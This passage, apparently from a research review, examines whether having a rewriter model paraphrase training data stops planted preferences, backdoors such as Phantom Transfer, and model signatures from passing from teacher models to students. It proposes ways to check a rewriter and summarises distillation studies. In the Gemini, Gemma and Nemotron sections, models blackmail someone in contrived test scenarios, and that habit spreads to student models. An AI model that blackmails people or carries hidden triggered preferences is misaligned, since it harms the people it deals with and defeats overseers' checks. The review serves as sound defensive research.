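The simplest check is to question the rewriter. Gisler and colleagues suggest that testing the model that generates the data, and recording where data came from, may work where inspecting the data fails. If a rewriter recommends fraud or keeps praising dolphins, a developer can reject it without training a student. But models' stated opinions correlate only moderately (0.41) with their rewriting bias, so a model that answers direct questions neutrally could still slant the text it rewrites.

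A more complete check is to test how the rewriter affects a student. The developer starts with human-written text that they trust, preferably from before language models were common and similar to the data they plan to rewrite. The rewriter paraphrases this text with the same prompt, settings and filters that the developer will use for the real dataset. The developer then trains two students from the same base model with the same method, one on the original text and one on the paraphrases. Any consistent difference between the students' dispositions comes from the rewriting.

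In the bread example, one student would be trained on a baker's explanation of why dough rises, and the other on the rewriter's version. If only the second came to prefer owls, the rewriter would be the likely source. The comparison also reveals habits that the rewriter shares with other models, which a comparison between two rewriters would miss.

*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) counts a bias as transferred only if the student shows it more than both the untrained model and a control student trained on unbiased data. The same standard is useful for interpreting the results of this check, where the control is the student trained on the original text. Without that control, a developer might attribute to the rewriter a change that any fine-tuning on the same subject would cause, such as half of the elephant effect.

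Even so, the rewriter may change a student's preferences without sharing them. Model-written text differs from human text in many ways, and unfamiliar training data can disturb unrelated preferences. Training a third student on paraphrases by a different model would help test for this. If both sets of paraphrases had the same effect, the cause would more likely be something common to model-written text than a trait of one rewriter.

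Feng and colleagues recommend testing with everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story, as well as direct questions, which can miss a trait. Their results on rank and dataset size suggest that a sensitive test should include both a low-rank student and one trained in the usual way, and use as much distinct text as possible.

The check also needs several students on each side, trained with different random seeds, because runs with identical settings can vary a lot. Even a careful check covers only the dispositions somebody thinks to ask about. It can't rule out a preference that appears only after a trigger, like the backdoor in *Phantom Transfer*.

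Text analysis offers a cheaper way to decide what to ask. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, used an embedding model to identify the subject of a planted preference. They subtracted the embedding of a clean model's answer from that of the suspect answer to the same prompt, averaged the differences over the dataset and looked for the nearest words. A developer could adapt this to a rewriter by averaging the change in embedding between each original text x and its paraphrase r(x):

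shift = average of [φ(r(x)) − φ(x)]

Here φ is the embedding. If the average shift pointed towards words about religion, for example, the developer would know to ask the student about religion.

On the *Phantom Transfer* datasets, the best version of the original method found a word related to the planted preference among the 20 nearest words in 97% of cases, with false matches in 7%. This version needed answers from a clean copy of the teacher. Without them, the best result was 57%, with false matches in 11%. One reason for the lower result is that the same preference appears in different words in different models. For a planted preference for the United Kingdom, the nearest words included "telly" and "bloke" for GPT-4.1 but "Antiques" and "Vintage" for Gemma. The rewriter check would avoid this problem by comparing each paraphrase with its own original, though the rewriter's general style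 would also contribute to the shift.

Jürß and Liò have not tested the method on paraphrases. It can detect a subject, but not whether the text approves of it. It would also probably miss a preference carried by wording whose average meaning barely changes, which is the kind Gisler and colleagues tried to create. Training a student would therefore still be necessary even if the method found nothing.

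## Studies of ordinary models with no planted trait or watermark

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the preferences, often with a single instruction. Ordinary models acquire their habits during training, and nobody knows in advance where those habits will appear in a text. Some studies test whether a classifier can still recognise a model's text after another model has rewritten it. Others look for a teacher model's habits in its student models.

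### Recognising a model after a rewrite

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer, using 10,000 answers from each model, and tested it on 1,000 more. They then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers, translate them into Chinese or summarise each in one paragraph, and trained a new classifier on each version. They did the same with four small open chat models and the base models behind them. The table shows how often each classifier was correct.

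| Text | Five chat models | Four open chat models | Four base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.8% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |
| Guessing | 20% | 25% | 25% |

When accuracy is close to 100%, a small drop can understate how much signal paraphrasing removes. For the five chat models, paraphrasing lowered the classifier's accuracy from 97.8% to 91.4%, but its error rate almost quadrupled, from 2.2% to 8.6%. Even so, most of the signal the classifier relied on survived paraphrasing.

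Classifiers that have never seen rewritten text do much worse. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), such classifiers identified which of four models had written a summary 85.9% of the time, but missed the source of at least 61% of rewritten summaries. Guessing would miss 75%. Most of the rewrites in that study were meant to imitate another model, which makes the test harder. The signature may remain even when a detector fails on rewritten text. A student trained on rewritten answers is more like a classifier retrained on rewritten text, because it also learns from that text directly.

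### Wording, layout and content

Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning reveals the source more than exact word choice does. The translation result supports this, since no English phrasing survives in Chinese. But a translation keeps the length of an answer, the order of its points and often its headings and lists. When the team replaced all the text with a placeholder, leaving only the formatting, a classifier still identified the five chat models with 73.1% accuracy. Accuracy was only 38.5% for the base models, which rarely use formatting, and paraphrasing also hid those models best. Some of the signal that survived in the chat models' answers was therefore probably formatting.

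Word choice alone is also enough. After the team removed punctuation and randomly shuffled the words of each answer, accuracy for the chat models was still 88.9%. Shuffled words also reveal what an answer was about, so this test doesn't separate wording from content. It does show that a rewriter that removes one kind of evidence leaves others that work nearly as well.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, separated these kinds of evidence more carefully, using newer models from eight families. They had GPT-4o mini paraphrase every answer in full, changing the words and sentence structure but keeping every fact and the broad organisation. In a further test, they cut the opening and closing words from each paraphrase and removed all formatting, capitals and punctuation. Guessing among the eight families would be right 12.5% of the time.

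| Evidence given to the classifier | Original | Paraphrased | Paraphrased and stripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, layout and punctuation | 52.4% | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Grammar and vocabulary statistics | 60.7% | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Words and letter sequences | 80.1% | 68.2% | 53.9% |
| Embedding of the whole answer | 66.0% | 57.8% | 41.9% |
| All combined | 81.4% | 71.9% | 55.9% |

Paraphrasing alone barely affected layout, as expected from the instructions. Individual words remained the best single clue even after the full treatment, probably because the rewriter kept names, technical terms and some phrasing.

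How much of the signal survives rewriting also depends on the model. *AttnDiff* (2026) tested three kinds of rewriting and scored how closely a model's text-based fingerprint still matched the reference, with 1 meaning identical. The score for CodeLlama, a programming model, stayed at about 0.95. For Llemma, a mathematics model, it fell from 0.89 to between 0.72 and 0.74.

Differences between families are a poor guide to planted traits, however, because an owl-loving teacher and a neutral one are the same model with different instructions, and their texts differ far less than Claude's and Gemini's do. Modarres and colleagues also compared pairs of models within the Llama family, which are more alike. A classifier distinguished Llama 3.1 8B's text from the 70B version's 62.1% of the time before paraphrasing and 55.8% after, where guessing would give 50%. Across the six Llama pairs, between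 48% and 74% of the accuracy above chance remained after a full paraphrase, compared with 86% for the eight families. The comparison is rough because the tasks had different numbers of options, but it suggests that paraphrasing hides small differences better than large ones.

In the same study, a classifier trained on other kinds of prompt recognised the model only 35.9% of the time when the task was to rewrite a supplied passage, compared with 84.7% for explanations and 95.3% for arguments and advice. A rewriter, which has to keep someone else's content, therefore seems to leave a much weaker signature than a model that chooses its own. A classifier trained on rewritten passages might do better, and a weak signature can still matter, since planted preferences have passed through faithful paraphrases.

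### Recognising a student's teacher

Students inherit these signatures. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the two students apart 98.9% of the time.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, tried to identify the teacher from the student's text alone. They trained GPT-2 students on summaries, reasoning or general answers from one of five larger models. Comparing the student's text with each teacher's for overall similarity was barely more accurate than guessing. The probability each teacher assigned to the student's text was also an unreliable guide, and Gemma assigned especially low probability to its own student's summaries.

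Grammatical patterns worked better. The team labelled each word with its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four, such as noun, verb, preposition, noun in "Yeast feeds on sugar". A simple classifier using these patterns identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. A classifier using short word sequences was right 44% to 68% of the time, and guessing would be right 20% of the time. The paper's text and results table give slightly different figures, but in both, the grammatical patterns were more accurate on most datasets and slightly less accurate on Alpaca's everyday instructions.

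A paraphrase could change these patterns only by restructuring the sentences. Replacing "Yeast feeds on sugar" with "Yeast lives on glucose" changes half the words but keeps the grammatical pattern, while "Sugar is what yeast eats" changes the pattern too. A rewriter that mainly swaps synonyms would therefore leave the most useful evidence in place. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't test paraphrased training data, so it isn't known how far restructuring would hide the teacher's identity.

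Later work suggests the inheritance is more robust. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) found that students with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters reproduced their teachers' grammatical patterns on several sets of test prompts, even after the researchers removed copied formatting. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) correctly identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of all seven publicly released student models it examined.

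### Recognition and behaviour

None of these results shows that a student acquired a worrying disposition. A classifier uses whatever separates the models most easily, which may be frequent use of headings or the word "certainly". A student can copy both habits without changing its opinions or becoming more likely to give harmful advice. The 91.4% accuracy after paraphrasing therefore doesn't estimate how much of a trait would survive.

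A classifier can also miss a bias that a student can learn from, because the bias may be too faint to detect in any one answer. In Modarres and colleagues' results, evidence accumulates even within a single answer. With paraphrased and stripped text, the classifier identified the model about 22% of the time from the first 50 words and about 50% of the time from the whole answer.

### Traits inherited from Gemini

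Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (June 2026) measured behaviour directly, studying three habits that Gemini 3 Flash has after fine-tuning. The model sometimes doubts that the year is 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year, it blackmails someone in a highly contrived test scenario, and it expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

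To find the source of these habits, the team fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, but with answers from different teacher models. The student showed both date confusion and blackmail when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It mostly showed neither when they came from the Chinese models Kimi and GLM, or when they were Olmo's original answers, which two other open models had written. Since only the answers changed, they must have caused most of the difference. Negative emotion barely depended on the teacher, so its cause probably lies elsewhere, perhaps in the prompts that Google normally uses.

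The team then looked for the answers responsible for each habit. For date confusion, they picked the 734 prompts where either Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. For blackmail, they picked the 540 where either answer involved role-play. Training on Gemini's answers for one of these sets and Olmo's for everything else was enough to produce the corresponding habit. Using Olmo's answers for the set and Gemini's for everything else removed it. But deleting the set and training on Gemini's remaining answers had almost no effect on the habit.

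Deletion and replacement both remove Gemini's answers to those prompts, but replacement also adds answers from a different model, which must account for most of its success. A student trained on another model's sensible handling of dates learns to handle them the same way. Without those examples, it apparently learns Gemini's behaviour from the thousands of Gemini answers that remain. So the signal is in the responses, including many with no obvious connection to the habit.

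A replacement answer differs from the original in content as well as wording, so this experiment doesn't test paraphrasing. Gemini's role-play would still be role-play after a faithful paraphrase, and the student's training data would contain no example of a model behaving differently. If the student learns the habit from the content of the answers, paraphrasing should work less well than replacement. The team could easily extend the experiment by having another model paraphrase Gemini's answers and comparing a student trained on the paraphrases with the existing students.

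Google DeepMind also trained student models on random mixtures of Gemini's and Olmo's answers. Date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share, while fewer Gemini answers seemed to be enough to increase blackmail. In one test, Gemini's answers to 89 prompts increased blackmail. At least one model had refused each of these prompts, so most were probably unsafe requests. A rewrite that neutralised most of the answers might therefore reduce date confusion considerably but blackmail much less.

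The team reads the results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights, which makes a signal tied to the teacher's exact weights unlikely. This difference is weaker evidence against hidden signals in general, since some planted preferences have passed between models with different starting weights through lists of numbers.

### The same test with open models

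*Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) repeated part of this work with teachers and students from different companies. Google's Gemma 4 31B blackmails almost every time in a version of the test scenario. Fine-tuning Nemotron, an Nvidia model, on Gemma's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts raised Nemotron's blackmail rate from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play left the rate at 26.2%. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from a Qwen model that rarely blackmails cut the rate to 8.7%.

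Conmy calls this replacement "rewriting", but the Qwen model answered the prompts afresh and didn't paraphrase Gemma's answers. Conmy lists as an open question whether rewriting the training data, possibly with a second model, could prevent transfer in many cases.

The transfer also depended on the student. The same Gemma answers produced almost no blackmail in a base model from the Qwen family. Negative emotion did pass from an older Gemma model to that Qwen base model, even after filtering removed every answer that a judge model rated even slightly negative. A student taught by Llama showed less distress, so the teacher mattered here, unlike in the Gemini experiment.

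### A censored teacher

Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids or softens politically sensitive subjects. GPT-OSS-120B did not pick up this habit, according to their paper *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, which the company CTGT published in July 2026.

The researchers measured censorship with matched pairs of questions, such as one about the famine during China's Great Leap Forward and one about the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four judge models from different American companies scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship. The gap between the two questions' scores separates avoidance of Chinese subjects from a general reluctance to discuss difficult ones. On 76 pairs about politics, the average gap was 45.5 points for DeepSeek, 0.4 for the original GPT-OSS and −1.4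 for the student. The difference between the student and the original GPT-OSS wasn't statistically significant.

CTGT has a commercial interest in this result because it sells distilled models to companies. Its chief executive, Cyril Gorlla, told Semafor that fear of inherited censorship is one reason financial firms hesitate to use models based on Chinese ones (*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). Semafor also reports that the models CTGT sells don't use Chinese models. The company has published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can check the measurement.

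The larger problem is that censorship had little chance to transfer in this experiment. In *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a forum post introducing the work, Gorlla writes that the team expected this outcome because the training data had no China-sensitive content and the two models started from different weights. A commenter quotes the company's figures of 176 and 181 training examples for two kinds of training. Planted preferences often need thousands of examples to transfer, even between models that share a base model. The result is reassuring for a company that trains a model on a few hundred finance problems, but it is little evidence about larger or broader datasets.

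Conmy got the opposite result with such a dataset. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects that China censors. Conmy trained the student, an American base model called Llama-3.2-3B, on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, after removing the four answers that a classifier flagged as China-sensitive. The student still denied about 35% of the facts, up from about 1% before training. Some of this increase may come from teaching a small base model to answer confidently, but adding honest answers to 660 questions about China lowered the rate to about 5%.

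The two studies differ in their models, training methods, subject matter and amount of data, so they don't show which difference determined the outcome. Early follow-up work mentioned by Conmy suggests that Qwen's answers on general politics may have passed on the censorship. A faithful paraphrase would keep the political positions in those answers.
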